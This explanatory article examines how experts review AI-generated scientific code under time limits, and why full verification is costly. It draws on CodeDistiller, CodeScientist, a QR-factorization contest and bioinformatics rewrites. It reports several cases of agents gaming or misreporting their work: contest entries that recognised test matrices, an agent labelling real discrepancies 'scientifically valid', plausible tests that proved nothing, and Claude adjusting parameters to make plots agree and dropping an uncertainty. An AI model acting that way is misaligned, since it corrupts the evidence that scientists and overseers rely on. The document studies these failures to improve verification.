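# Time-restricted expert review of AI-generated scientific code and how it differs from exhaustive verification

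## What is a time-restricted expert review of AI-generated scientific code?

In a time-restricted expert review, a scientist has limited time to read a program's code, look at its results and any figures, and judge whether the program as a whole seems correct. Researchers who build AI systems for scientific programming rely on such reviews because exhaustive verification can take far longer than producing the program. Exhaustive verification is the ideal of checking a program against its specification, known solutions and published results until no reasonable doubt remains. A review is best understood as a fallible measurement, usually with a yes-or-no result.

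Scientific code is any program whose output serves as scientific evidence, such as a simulation of atoms in an alloy, a statistical model of an epidemic, or a short script that cleans a table of measurements and fits a line through it. *SWE-bench Science* (2026), a set of 119 repair tasks from scientific software projects, starts from the observation that software is increasingly part of the scientific instrument, so a fault in the code can damage the evidence as well as the program. In *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, O'Brien (2025) notes that even a one-line error can undo a conclusion that looked sound, and cites retracted papers as examples.

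### How an AI agent writes, runs and debugs code

A language model on its own writes a program in one go without running it, while a coding agent is a language model with tools that let it run the program, read the output and error messages, and revise. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, tested such agents on problems that use the finite element method, a standard way of computing how solid bodies bend, stretch and vibrate. In their simplest set-up, the agent runs and revises its program until it chooses to submit. The surrounding software accepts the submission only if the most recent run ended with exit code 0, the number a program returns when it finishes without crashing.

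*CodeDistiller*, the running case here, has a similar loop. Jansen, Hassan and Narasimha (2025) built it to turn public materials science code repositories into short working examples that other AI agents could borrow from when running experiments. They listed 30 popular Python libraries in the field, found 3,802 active, openly licensed GitHub repositories that mentioned at least one of them, and drew 250 at random.

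For each repository, a language model reads each file, labels its type (such as code, documentation, script or data), and scores its relevance. A model then uses the highest-scoring files to write a Python program, a list of the libraries it needs, a script that sets up and starts it, and a description of what the example is and is not suitable for. The program runs in a cloud container. The system saves the log, results file and printed output, and encourages the use of figures that a person could check. An LLM judge, a language model that rates output in place of a person, reviews these outputs and decides whether the code worked. If it finds a problem, the code-writing model rewrites the program and runs it again, typically for at most eight rounds. Successful examples took about two rounds and 14 to 20 minutes on average, depending on the model.

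The loop ends when a language model judges the output convincing, so every example that reaches a human reviewer as a success has already been screened for looking right. This screening removes most of the faults that show on the surface but does not reliably remove the others.

### Who counts as a domain expert

A domain expert is a person trained in the science that the code serves. Domain experts don't need software training, and often lack it. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that around half of the scientists who program never had any formal training in it. They also say that research groups test and review code inconsistently, if at all.

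A time-restricted review looks much like what scientists already do with AI-generated code, except that the reviewer checks it for someone else and writes down a verdict. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 written accounts in which researchers described one task and how they had judged the result. Just over half (52.8%) mentioned running the code, 22.5% inspecting the output, 19.4% reading the code and 16.2% looking at a plot. Only 2.8% mentioned automated tests, and 2.0% a check by a colleague. These are recollections of single episodes, so the real rates may differ.

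How well the expert knows the material varies a good deal between evaluations. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoMat, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce claims from published papers. Seven experts (four doctoral students and three postdoctoral researchers) worked on its claims, and each run sampled for human scoring went to the expert who had written the original study. In CodeDistiller, one expert with a graduate degree in materials science judged examples from dozens of repositories. All of these reviewers are domain experts, but a reviewer who wrote the study knows which undocumented choices matter in it, which even a well-trained outsider has to guess.

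### The three questions in CodeDistiller

The expert reviewed examples from 50 repositories. Jansen and colleagues picked these from the repositories that the LLM judge had marked as successful for all three of the models they tried (GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). They gave preference to repositories that really concerned materials science, since by their estimate about half of those the search had caught did not. The expert answered three yes/no questions about each example:

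1. Did the code run without error? The expert inspected the output and checked that log files were present.
2. Does the code show the repository's main function? If the repository is a molecular dynamics simulator, the example has to simulate molecular dynamics. Drawing a plot or writing a configuration file is not enough.
3. Does the output appear correct, and faithful to what one would expect?

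The expert had ample material to review. According to the documentation in the project's public repository, cognitiveailab's *CodeDistiller*, each output package contains the program, its logs, the raw results, any figures or other files meant for people to view, and a readable summary. The expert's spreadsheet for the 50 repositories is also public, so outsiders can check the verdicts.

The third question is only whether the output *appears* correct. Jansen and colleagues explain that establishing actual correctness could, at the extreme, require the expert to write a large set of tests, run the example on several problems with known answers, and confirm that the results match the literature. Their expert instead examined the code, the results and any generated data or figures, and made a good-faith effort to judge correctness. They fairly call this a "time-restricted proxy evaluation rather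 than an exhaustive evaluation".

Jansen and colleagues use "time-restricted" to describe a level of effort well short of what full checking would need, but they give no time limit per example. The only duration they mention for expert work, "several weeks", is for a separate task in which the expert compared pairs of experiment reports. So a reader cannot tell whether a typical example got five minutes or an hour, and two teams could use the same label even if one spent ten times as long on each example.

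### Proxies and the ways they fail

A proxy is an easier measurement used in place of the quantity of interest. Exit code 0 is a proxy for working code because it is easy to read and working programs usually return it. In the finite element study, it was the only result that the agent's last run was automatically required to show. In 14 of the failed trials, the agent changed its code after testing it and submitted the new version without checking it. CodeDistiller uses an LLM judge as a proxy for the expert, whose verdict of "appears correct" is itself a proxy for correctness.

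The expert's proxy is hard to trust completely because of silent errors, which let the program finish normally and return a wrong but plausible result. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), which compared AI reviewers with human ones on statistical analyses, gives two examples. One disease model counted recoveries in a variable that the rest of the analysis treated as new infections. A curve of recoveries rises and falls much as a curve of infections does, so the figure would probably still look like an epidemic. Another analysis set the yearly cycle to 365 observations, although its data covered only trading days, and a year has about 252 of those.

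Some silent failures are easier to spot. *PRBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reproduce physics papers, describes a case in computational electrodynamics where the agent's scripts ran to completion without an error but produced no output. Anyone who checked the results would have noticed.

One of the two errors a reviewer can make is false acceptance, which means passing code that is wrong. *CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated research system whose debugging machinery CodeDistiller later adapted. One paper written by the system reported that an agent that builds a graph of its surroundings and verifies the graph before using it outperforms an agent that skips the verification. Three outside reviewers saw the paper, and two rated the work as sound enough. A member of the team then read the code and found that both agents picked their actions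 at random and never used their graphs.

False rejection means failing code that is correct. *SciCode-Verified* (2026), an audit of a benchmark of research coding problems, found 262 defects, of which 192 caused the benchmark to reject correct solutions. In one problem, the reference answer had the wrong sign for a rotation, so a program with the right sign failed. That comparison was automatic, but a human expert who checks code against a misremembered formula or a textbook with a different sign convention would make the same mistake.

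The two kinds of proxy in CodeDistiller, an LLM judge and a human expert, also have different effects when they are wrong. If the LLM judge wrongly accepts an example, the example enters the library, and other agents may copy from it. The human expert checked only a sample afterward, so a wrong verdict from the expert distorts the reported success rate (74% for the best model) but doesn't change the library.

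### Four claims that go by the name of "correct"

When somebody reports that an AI system's code "works", they may mean that the code ran, that it did what the user asked, that its output is right, or that the scientific conclusion follows. These claims need separate evidence, because for any two of them there are cases where one is true and the other is false.

*The code ran.* A log settles this almost completely, and it is worth little by itself, as the empty electrodynamics output shows.

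To check that *the code did what the user asked*, someone has to read the program, or at least the part that performs the main task. The agents with the unused graphs ran without trouble and produced real scores, but for a different experiment. CodeDistiller's second question addresses this claim, although it excluded no examples in that sample, since for each model the share that showed the main function equaled the share that ran. Only the question about output lowered the count further.

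An expert may be asked to judge whether the code's output is right. Code can follow its instructions and still give wrong numbers, most simply because the instructions contain a mistake. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that an agent which implements a model from a published description tends to reproduce the description's errors. Output can also be right for some inputs and wrong for others. Hamdi and colleagues describe a trial in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a solver for the vibration of three-dimensional bodies and tested it only on a unit cube aligned with the axes. The tests passed, but the solver then failed on a distorted mesh. An expert who sees a good result from one run still has to judge whether the code will work on other inputs, which is the judgement that matters for a library of reusable examples.

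The scientific conclusion may not follow even if the code is correct. CodeScientist reported that a custom planning agent beat a standard agent on a simulated cooking task, and all three outside reviewers rated the result as sound and at least incrementally novel. When the internal reviewer reran the experiment with more samples, the effect failed to replicate. The same happened to two other results with equally good ratings. If the only problem was too few samples, reviewers could not have found a bug however long they read the code. CodeDistiller's protocol has no question about conclusions because an example of how to use a library doesn't make a scientific claim. That omission matters once an agent uses the example to do research.

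A yes to a higher one of the four claims does not guarantee a yes to those below it, as a case in AutoMat shows. The published claim was that a neural network predicts the phases of certain alloys with an accuracy of about 0.89 on test samples within a given temperature range. The agent got 0.8894. But it did not know which of the 35 input columns held the temperature, and it guessed wrong. It then tried several ranges of values and kept the combination that came closest to the published figure. Because the agent did not follow the procedure in the claim, the matching number is almost no evidence of how the network performs in that temperature range.

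Huang and colleagues score each run from 1 to 5 on separate dimensions. This run scored 5 for execution and 5 for accuracy of the result, but 3 for fidelity to the method and 2 for scientific rigor. Its overall score was 4, "mostly reproduced", which counts as a success in the benchmark.

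## Why is it costly to show that scientific code is correct?

Exhaustively verifying CodeDistiller's examples would have taken a lot of time. It would also have been hard because most such checks compare a program's output with the right answer, and people often write research code because they don't know that answer.

### Programs whose answer nobody knows

A test oracle is any means of knowing the right output for a given input. A program that sorts names has an easy one, since anybody can see whether the list is in order. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, the classic account of programs that lack an oracle, Weyuker (1982) called a program non-testable if no oracle exists, or if one exists in theory but is too hard to use in practice. Her examples include programs written to find an unknown answer and programs that produce too much output to check. A large molecular dynamics simulation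 is usually both. Nobody knows beforehand how the atoms will move, and the output may be the positions of a million atoms at each of thousands of time steps.

Weyuker also pointed out that a tester can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. A materials scientist who sees a negative density can reject the program at once. Much of the usefulness of a quick expert review comes from this ability. But a plausible result doesn't show that the code is correct, because code with a silent error can also produce one.

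Computational scientists divide checking into verification and validation. Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that those equations describe the thing under study. A program for the temperature of a metal rod may solve the heat equation to ten digits and still mispredict a real rod, because the real one loses heat through its sides and the equation has no term for that. Verification needs only mathematics, but validation needs measurements, however carefully the code is written.

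Even verification rarely ends in a plain match or mismatch. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three effects that can make a correct program's output differ from the exact answer. The problem may be sensitive, so that tiny errors in the data greatly change the solution. The method may be approximate because it stops after finitely many steps. The computer also rounds intermediate results. If two programs disagree in the sixth digit, someone has to work out how large these effects should be to tell whether the disagreement points to an error.

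### How little a clean run of tests proves

A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10^19. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Most scientific programs take far larger inputs.

Testers therefore check only a sample of inputs. If a program fails on a fraction *p* of its inputs, the chance that *n* independent random tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives the largest *p* compatible with *n* passes at 95% confidence. This is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show at this confidence level that a program fails on fewer than 1 input in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, and it must know the right answer to each. If an expert takes ten minutes to establish each answer, this takes 500 hours.

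A reviewer who sees one good run has *n* = 1, for which the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate. The reviewer must base any further conclusions about other inputs on reading the code and knowing the science.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs users will supply, and that nobody has fitted the program to the tests. A contest in the summer of 2026 shows how badly the rule can fail when these assumptions don't hold. GPU MODE, a community of graphics processor programmers, invited participants "and your agents" to write the fastest code for QR factorization, which splits a matrix *A* into a matrix *Q* with perpendicular columns of length one and an upper triangular matrix *R*.

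This case is unusually well suited to testing because a checker can judge the output without knowing the answer in advance. The contest's checker measured how well the two factors reproduced *A* and how far *Q* was from having its required property. The first error could be at most 20*n*ε times the size of *A*, and the second at most 100*n*ε, where *n* is here the number of rows and ε = 2^−23 is the spacing of single-precision numbers near 1. The contest ran each entry on 22 test cases and then on 12 more that counted for the ranking.

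Fountoulakis and colleagues ran the top five entries, which had all passed every contest test, on 1,050 test cases from the contest's own generator and checked the results with the contest's own checker. In order of rank, the entries failed 155, 46, 327, 3 and 357 times. The baseline, a standard NVIDIA routine, never failed.

If the original 34 cases had been a fair random sample, passing all of them would have implied a failure rate below about 9%. But three of the five entries failed on 15%, 31% and 34% of the new cases, partly because four of the five contained code that recognized the generator's test matrices and treated them specially. One checked four matrices in a batch and, if they matched a known pattern, processed only 768 of the 1,024 columns. The developer of one audited entry, a newcomer to QR, described nearly 2,000 experiments with coding agents in fifteen days. Agents that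 make so many attempts against a fixed set of tests will tend to find whatever the tests don't cover.

The audit spread its cases evenly over ten types of matrix, so these percentages are not the rates an ordinary user would see. Even if nobody had tuned it to the tests, a program that fails on 3 inputs in 1,050, like the entry with three failures, would pass 34 random tests about 91% of the time.

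### Stronger checks, roughly from cheap to expensive

The quickest check is to run the program on a problem that somebody has already solved by hand. Exact formulas exist for the bending of a simple beam or the cooling of a sphere, and comparing the program's output with one takes minutes. But problems that can be solved this way are simple and symmetrical, so they leave much of the code unused. The vibration solver that worked on a unit cube and failed on a distorted mesh had passed this kind of test.

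When no solved problem is close enough to the real one, a developer can create one using the method of manufactured solutions. For the rod discussed earlier, with both ends at temperature zero, the steady temperature *u* obeys −*k* *u*″ = *f*, where *k* is the conductivity and *f* is the heat that each point receives. Normally *f* is given and the program finds *u*. The developer instead picks a solution, say *u* = sin(π*x*), and puts it into the equation to get *f* = *k*π² sin(π*x*). Given this *f*, the program should return sin(π*x*). The algebra takes a minute for one equation but is a serious job for a dozen coupled equations in three dimensions, and a mistake in it looks just like a bug in the program.

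The manufactured solution also makes it possible to test the order of convergence. A program like this divides the rod into cells of width *h* and replaces *u*″ by a difference between neighbouring values. For the usual three-point formula, theory predicts an error proportional to *h*², so the error should fall by a factor of four whenever the developer halves *h*. The observed order is the base-2 logarithm of that factor, and it should come out at 2. Here are the largest errors for a rod of length 1, for a correct program and for two programs with faults:

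| Cell width *h* | Correct program | Heat source read half a cell off | Conductivity 10% too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.00827 | 0.0354 | 0.00827 |
| 1/20 | 0.00206 | 0.0170 | 0.00206 |
| 1/40 | 0.00051 | 0.0084 | 0.00051 |
| Observed order, last two rows | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The half-cell fault is a typical indexing mistake. On the finest grid its error is less than 1% of the peak temperature, so a reviewer would hardly see it in a plot. The order of convergence reveals it immediately, because the error halves with each grid refinement when it should fall to a quarter.

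The program with the wrong conductivity passes the order test. The developer built *f* from the value of *k* stored in the program, and the program divided by the same wrong value, so the mistake cancelled out. In real use the heat source comes from outside the program, so the mistake doesn't cancel and every temperature is 11% too high on every grid. An order test checks how the program solves its equation and can't detect a wrong number that the program and the test both take from the same place.

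Convergence tests also need computing time. In three dimensions, halving the cell width gives eight times as many cells, so running three successive grids takes at least 73 times as much computing time as running the coarsest alone (1 + 8 + 64), and more if the time steps must shrink too.

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should change when the input changes. For example, doubling the heat source should double the temperature of the rod, and rotating a molecule should leave its energy unchanged. These rules can be tested without knowing the correct output, so they directly address Weyuker's problem. Each test takes only an extra run or two, but finding good relations requires someone who knows the science. The tests also miss any fault that preserves the relation, such as a wrong conductivity, because the rod's temperature still doubles with the heat source.

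Independent reimplementation, which also goes back to Weyuker, means writing a second program for the same task and comparing the two. This used to double the cost of a project, but coding agents have made it far cheaper. Agreement still doesn't show that the programs are correct, because they may share a mistake, for instance if both follow a paper that contains an error. Language models may be especially prone to sharing mistakes. *SciCode-Verified* describes a fluid-flow problem whose text specified a non-standard form of the equations. When GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 worked without the expert-written background notes, all three silently replaced it with the textbook form. A researcher comparing their programs would have found that they agreed on the wrong formulation.

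Agreement with published data is the main check in this list that addresses validation. It takes more work because the researcher has to rebuild the conditions of the original study, including choices that the paper never mentions. Code that should fail this check can also pass it easily. The AutoMat agent that tried several temperature ranges and kept the best match got the published number without following the published method.

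Formal proof is the most exhaustive form of verification. A person or an AI system states exactly what the program should do, and a proof checker confirms every step of an argument that the program does so for all inputs within the stated assumptions. No number of tests can guarantee this. Until recently, the labour required made formal proof impractical for nearly all scientific code.

### Eight projects that had something to compare with

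Projects that rewrote or sped up existing scientific software show most clearly how much work a good comparison takes in practice. In 2026, a group led by OpenAI staff collected eight such cases, nearly all from computational biology, in *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues). The group asked each team how it had used coding agents and what evidence had convinced it that the result was valid.

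| Project | What the team compared against | Difficulties on the way |
|---|---|---|
| MHCflurry, which predicts which protein fragments immune cells can see; moved to a new machine-learning library | The old version's predictions for 315 combinations | Small numerical differences, some from mismatched default settings |
| rustar-aligner, a rewrite of STAR, which matches RNA fragments to a genome | STAR's own output, fragment by fragment | Bugs on top of bugs at about 90% agreement, then more faults in pipeline trials |
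| RustQC, one program in place of 15 quality-control tools | The original tools' output within a working pipeline | Edge cases that appeared only at realistic data volumes |
| HelixForge, which inserts known mutations into real DNA data | BamSurgeon, the standard tool, with the same inputs and random seeds | Overlapping edits that gave plausible but wrong genomes |
| hifiasm, a genome assembler; speed-ups only | The order of DNA fragments in the original program's assembly | A smaller speed gain on human data (14.7%) than on synthetic data (25.1%) |
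| cyvcf2, which reads files of genetic variants; new build system | The existing test suite | Small missing checks, which human reviewers and other agents found |
| bayesm, a package of Bayesian statistical models | The original package's average estimates | Defects in two added features |
| HI.SIM, which simulates DNA sequencing; speed-ups only | Byte-identical output | A buffer-size error that some simulated data exposed |

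In seven of the eight projects, people designed the comparison and judged the result. In the eighth, HI.SIM, the agent built its own benchmark after a single prompt. This could work because the target was byte-identical output, which can be checked without interpretation.

The teams report that the "last mile" took more effort than writing the code. The first version of RustQC took days, but getting its output to match that of the original tools took another month of heavy human oversight. Its developer checked the code by comparing outputs rather than reading it line by line. The agent usually detected the remaining small differences but tended to label them "scientifically valid" and continue.

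With rustar-aligner, the agents got stuck at about 90% agreement with the original STAR because several bugs overlapped. Fixing any one of them made some test worse, so the agents undid the fix. The team got further only when it let the agents add diagnostic output to both programs and follow single fragments through each until the programs diverged. Agreement then rose above 99.8% on 10,000 fragments of yeast RNA.

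A reviewer who saw that figure would probably have passed the program. Trials in a full analysis pipeline then revealed three more faults. The program put unmapped fragments in the wrong counters. It shifted the quality scores by 33, which doubled the reported average quality. It also dropped some fields that a later program needed, which degraded that program's estimates of gene activity. The 99.8% figure covered five properties of each match, and none of these faults involved them.

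RustQC's developer likewise validated the program on public data from several organisms and found that many edge cases appeared only at realistic data volumes. For hifiasm, the synthetic test had required perfect agreement in the order of the fragments. On real human data, the new version's overlap count differed from the original's by 43 out of 10.77 million. The team reasonably took this as a sign that the two assemblies were almost identical, though it did not show that they were the same.

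The bayesm case is the best warning about summary statistics, but two parts of it are easy to confuse. The basic rewrite's average estimates stayed within the team's tolerance, a quarter of a standard deviation of the original's estimates, and an engineer spent less than five hours guiding the rewrite.

The problem arose in an added feature, a version of a related package called HART, which lets people's preferences depend nonlinearly on their characteristics. On data about 946 bank customers, its predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with those of the original HART. Yet the averages for 11 of the 14 coefficients fell outside the same tolerance, and one was off by 1.2 standard deviations. A constant shift or stretch doesn't change a correlation, and a correlation computed over a table of customers and coefficients may mostly reflect large differences between coefficients. The agent had used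 one fixed constant to pull all the estimates toward zero, whereas the original adjusts the pull to each coefficient's scale.

A second added feature, a new sampling method, had a bug that reversed the step sizes, so the sampler took its smallest steps where it needed the largest. The first tests passed despite the bug because their parameters all had roughly the same spread. The bug showed up in a model where one parameter's spread was about nine times that of the others.

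Comparing averages did not reveal another defect in the same feature. The team found it with simulation-based calibration, a statistical method related to the manufactured solution. The tester draws "true" parameter values at random, simulates data from them, runs the program on those data, and records where the true value ranks among the program's estimates. If the program is correct, every rank is equally likely, but here the ranks were skewed to one side. The final checks took 500 to 1,000 such repetitions per model.

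The contributors wrote these accounts themselves, after the event, and Li and colleagues did not reproduce every result. The selected projects mostly turned out well, and OpenAI sells coding agents, so any resulting bias should favour the agents. That makes the reports of difficulty more believable. Most of these teams also had a trusted older program to compare with, which a scientist who asks an agent for a new simulation would not have.

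### When the reference answer is wrong

The known answer used to check scientific code may itself be wrong, even when scientists write the tests, as they did for the SciCode benchmark. *SciCode-Verified* audited that benchmark and found 192 defects that made it reject correct solutions. Only someone with specialist knowledge of the physics or mathematics could recognize 150 of them.

Many of the defects are matters of convention. One problem asks for a QR factorization, whose last step can either flip the sign of a column or leave it alone. Both versions are valid, but the instructions didn't specify which to use, and the test accepted only one. Other tests required a particular sequence of random numbers, or agreement to one part in 10^15, which is tighter than a correct program can be expected to achieve in ordinary double-precision arithmetic. Another required six vectors from a calculation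 whose starting point was so symmetrical that only four could exist, so no program could complete the intended run. One problem had no unique answer, and the team dropped it.

Twelve models solved between 45% and 60% of the subproblems before the repairs and between 84% and 98% after them. All the reviewers belonged to the team that wrote the paper, so an outside audit might change some of these numbers, but probably not enough to erase a gain of 29 to 40 points for every model. Dong (2026), who tests AI auditors on SciCode programs in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, accordingly warns that some of the code the paper counts as defective may be correct.

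Only 8 of the defects were overly lenient tests. Such tests may be that rare, or more may have gone unnoticed because people investigate surprising failures but not passes.

Finding these defects took a lot of work. A reviewer had to derive each problem's answers afresh, and a second pass was then needed to try to refute every defect on the list. Any large set of tests requires similar work. If 1% of the answers in a set of 3,000 are wrong, a correct program will fail about 30 tests, and each time an expert has to find out whether the program or the answer is wrong.

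### What AI has done to the price of tests and proofs

Tests now take little effort to write and run. Fountoulakis and colleagues used two commercial coding agents, under human direction, to audit the contest entries. Finding out whether the tests are any good still takes a lot of work. One contributor to the field report, who was building a data compression library, found that the agent kept writing simplified methods that were wrong, along with plausible tests that passed but proved nothing. He caught these by reading the code at every step.

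The time and money needed for formal proofs have fallen more steeply, at least in general software. *SpecAgent* (2026), a system in which AI agents write the formal specifications that a proof tool needs, takes about 28 minutes per program. The paper contrasts this with an earlier project in which people spent five months on a single parser, but the programs aren't comparable, so the two figures don't give a reliable speedup. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that agents verified xv6, a small operating system, in 102 days for under $3,000 in subscriptions, plus cloud machine rental. In *Vero* (2026), which asks agents to build and verify whole software repositories, the cheapest configuration cost $106 per completed repository and the most expensive cost $464, although some of the underlying costs are estimates.

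Numerical code is harder to prove correct because computer arithmetic breaks the rules of ordinary algebra. With floating-point numbers, the order of an addition can change the sum. Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, account for this, whereas earlier systems reasoned about idealized real numbers or integers. An agent writes a short program for a graphics processor, and fixed translators turn both that program and its high-level specification into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. An automatic solver then tries to prove that the two agree. If it fails, a second agent either builds the proof step by step or explains why the program is wrong. A separate tool checks that parallel threads don't interfere. Working through 30 basic neural-network operations on one ordinary workstation took about 14 hours with GPT-5.6 Terra and about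 9 with Claude Opus 5.

Those are small building blocks. Proofs for larger numerical methods need theorems about how errors accumulate, and few of these have been machine-checked. Fountoulakis and colleagues found only 13 among the roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas in Mathlib, the main Lean library. They are using AI agents to build their own library, which has reached 1.7 million lines.

A library of formalized results saves time when it contains something relevant. In an experiment with 60 statements from research papers, an agent produced accepted proofs every time, with or without the library. Access to the library cut the time by 57% when one suitable result was available and added 3% when none was. Formalizing material from one book for the library takes months of continuous use of a model. The team paid $1,200 a month for six subscriptions, but one 13-hour run at metered prices cost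 about $1,300. At that rate, a month of continuous use would cost about $70,000.

A reviewer who needs to trust only one result can sometimes certify that result without proving the program correct. For a system of linear equations, a checker can substitute the computed solution into the equations and measure how far the two sides differ. That difference, combined with a bound on how sensitive the solution is to small changes in the equations, gives a maximum for the error in the solution, regardless of who or what wrote the code. The check doesn't show that the program will be correct on other inputs.

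Even with a complete proof, people must still judge several things, including whether the formal statement matches what the scientist meant. In the library project, agents other than the author compare each statement with its source, but Fountoulakis and colleagues acknowledge that the agents can all make the same mistake.

The assumptions may also fail when the program runs. The library's error bounds assume that no number becomes too large or too small for the computer to represent. Bounds of this kind don't cover runs like those of the QR contest's winner, which returned infinite or undefined values on some inputs. Browne and colleagues assume that functions such as the exponential behave identically in the specification and in the finished program, but the functions can differ when one runs on an ordinary processor and the other on a graphics processor. The researchers also accept the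 automatic solver's result without checking it separately.

Even a rigorous proof that a program solves its equations is only verification. Someone could prove that the rod program returns the solution of −*k* *u*″ = *f* to within a known error for every *k* and every *f*. If the input file contained the wrong conductivity, the temperatures would still be 11% too high, even though the theorem was true.

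## What can an expert find by reading the code?

A reviewer who doesn't have time for a convergence test or a second implementation can still read the code. The best evidence of what reading it adds comes from the CodeScientist project. Jansen and colleagues first showed their system's results to people who saw only the papers, then had someone read the code and repeat the experiments.

### Seven results that failed after their papers had passed

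CodeScientist runs experiments on AI agents in simulated text environments. It tried 50 research ideas five times each and flagged 19 of them because at least one of the five runs had produced something interesting. Three outside researchers who had published in the field read the machine-written papers and rated each for soundness and novelty. Thirteen results passed on both counts with at least two of the three. One of the project's own authors then went through the code and logs, tried to repeat each result with more samples, and could veto any that didn't hold up. Six survived. These are the seven that did not:

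| Reported result | Outside reviewers who rated it sound | Why the author rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| A custom planning agent beats a standard agent | 3 of 3 | Effect vanished with more samples |
| An agent that maps locations beats a standard agent | 3 of 3 | Effect vanished with more samples |
| An agent that keeps a history of its actions beats a standard agent | 3 of 3 | Effect vanished with more samples |
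| An agent that tracks social relationships in a graph does no better than a simpler one | 3 of 3 | Over-simple benchmark, few samples, unvalidated LLM judge |
| An agent applies templates of actions learned from training data | 3 of 3 | Agent partly hard-coded, with no language model in it |
| An agent that verifies its graph beats one that doesn't | 2 of 3 | Neither agent used its graph |
| An agent that predicts what objects can do beats a random agent | 2 of 3 | Baseline too weak |

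Only more runs could expose the three effects that vanished. A reader of one program also can't see how many others the system tried. Suppose an idea has no real effect and each run has a 5% chance of producing a spurious one. The chance that at least one of five runs produces a spurious effect is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. CodeScientist's figure would differ because only 41% of its runs finished and a language model decided what counted as interesting.

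The other four rejections came from reading, though probably not all of them required the code. The last result in the table mentions its random baseline in the headline. Three other results also beat only a random agent, and most of the outside reviewers had rated those unsound, so they could have objected to this one too. The over-simple benchmark was probably visible in its paper as well. That leaves two results out of 13, the unused graph and the partly hard-coded agent, for which someone had to read the code.

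Such a fault takes work to find because the programs averaged 506 lines and, as Jansen and colleagues warn, the offending code may be a single line. Much of the rest does what the paper describes. The program with the unused graph did build a graph, so a reviewer who searched for one would have found it. To catch the fault, the reviewer has to start at the line where the agent picks its action and trace back what that choice depends on. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some faults of this kind, so they call the six survivors "candidate discoveries".

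Peer reviewers seldom examine code this closely. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. In one case, the AI found an apparent error in the raw code that, if real, made the paper's core data wrong. One scientist remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened that code.

All the CodeScientist figures depend on one reader, who was also an author. That person had an interest in the system's success, which could have led them to veto too few results, but also knew how the system tended to behave, which probably helped. By reading the code, they found problems in 4 of the 13 results, a sample so small that the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 9% to 61%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, wrote the programs, and newer models may make different errors.

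### What shows in the code and what doesn't

Reading code works best when the mistake is written in the program and the expert knows what should be there. Invented data is the clearest example. One CodeScientist experiment, which the outside reviewers had already rejected, was supposed to compare environments built from templates with environments built by hand. The program contained both sets ready-made, which determined the result in advance. An expert can find this kind of mistake without running the code by checking where each number comes from.

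A missing step is also fairly easy to see if the reader knows the plan. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, describe an example from an earlier automated research system, which they ran with GPT-4o. The experiment concerned cross-validation, which splits a dataset into parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the others. The program was meant to try two, three, four and five parts, but it always used two. It also never reran the standard method for comparison. The new method appeared more accurate, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because its design can only save computing time. The reader had little code to search, because the system had added just 818 characters to a program of 6,260.

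Spotting a wrong formula depends more on the reader. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) lists faults that are wrong only by a field's conventions, such as dividing an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days when the contract counts actual days, or interpolating interest rates linearly where the convention is log-linear. A professional programmer would see ordinary arithmetic, but someone who works with these quantities has a fair chance of questioning the line, which is the main reason to have a scientist review scientific code.

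A leading expert can still miss a fault. In *vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in the theory of the strong nuclear force. The first full draft looked professional and its plots matched expectations, but on reading it he found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots agree. Later he found that it had dropped one source of uncertainty from an error band because it seemed too large, and had then smoothed the curve. The formula on which the whole paper rested was also wrong, but he missed this at first because it "looked good and was natural". Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it, and he needed hours to confirm that this was the problem. Much of what he checked was algebra in a draft paper, so the example is better evidence about reviewing formulas than about reviewing code.

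Reading is a poor way to find numerical instability, because the formula on the page may be correct. The variance of a set of numbers equals the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. For the values 100,000,001, 100,000,002 and 100,000,003, the variance is 2/3, but a program that applies this formula in ordinary double-precision arithmetic returns 0. The squares are around 10^16, where the computer can represent only every second whole number, so rounding wipes out the small difference between the two terms. An expert who checks the line against a textbook will find that it matches. A specialist in numerical methods might recognize the danger, but it matters only if the data are likely to have a large mean and a small spread, which the code may not show.

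Errors inside libraries are even harder to find, because the reader sees only the call. More than a thousand papers have used galpy, a Python library for the motions of stars in galaxies. In *galpy with differentiable, accelerated backends*, Bovy (2026) describes a large extension of the library, with nearly all the code written by Claude, and lists where the results changed. For one family of disk models, the older version had drawn random stars whose average rotation speed was off by a few per cent, although galpy's tests covered 99.94% of its code. A correct script that called this function could still have given biased results. For another model, galpy had left the accuracy of an equation solver at a widely used library's default of one part in 1,000. Tightening it changed some results by up to about that much. A reader can easily miss a default setting because it doesn't have to appear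 in the code.

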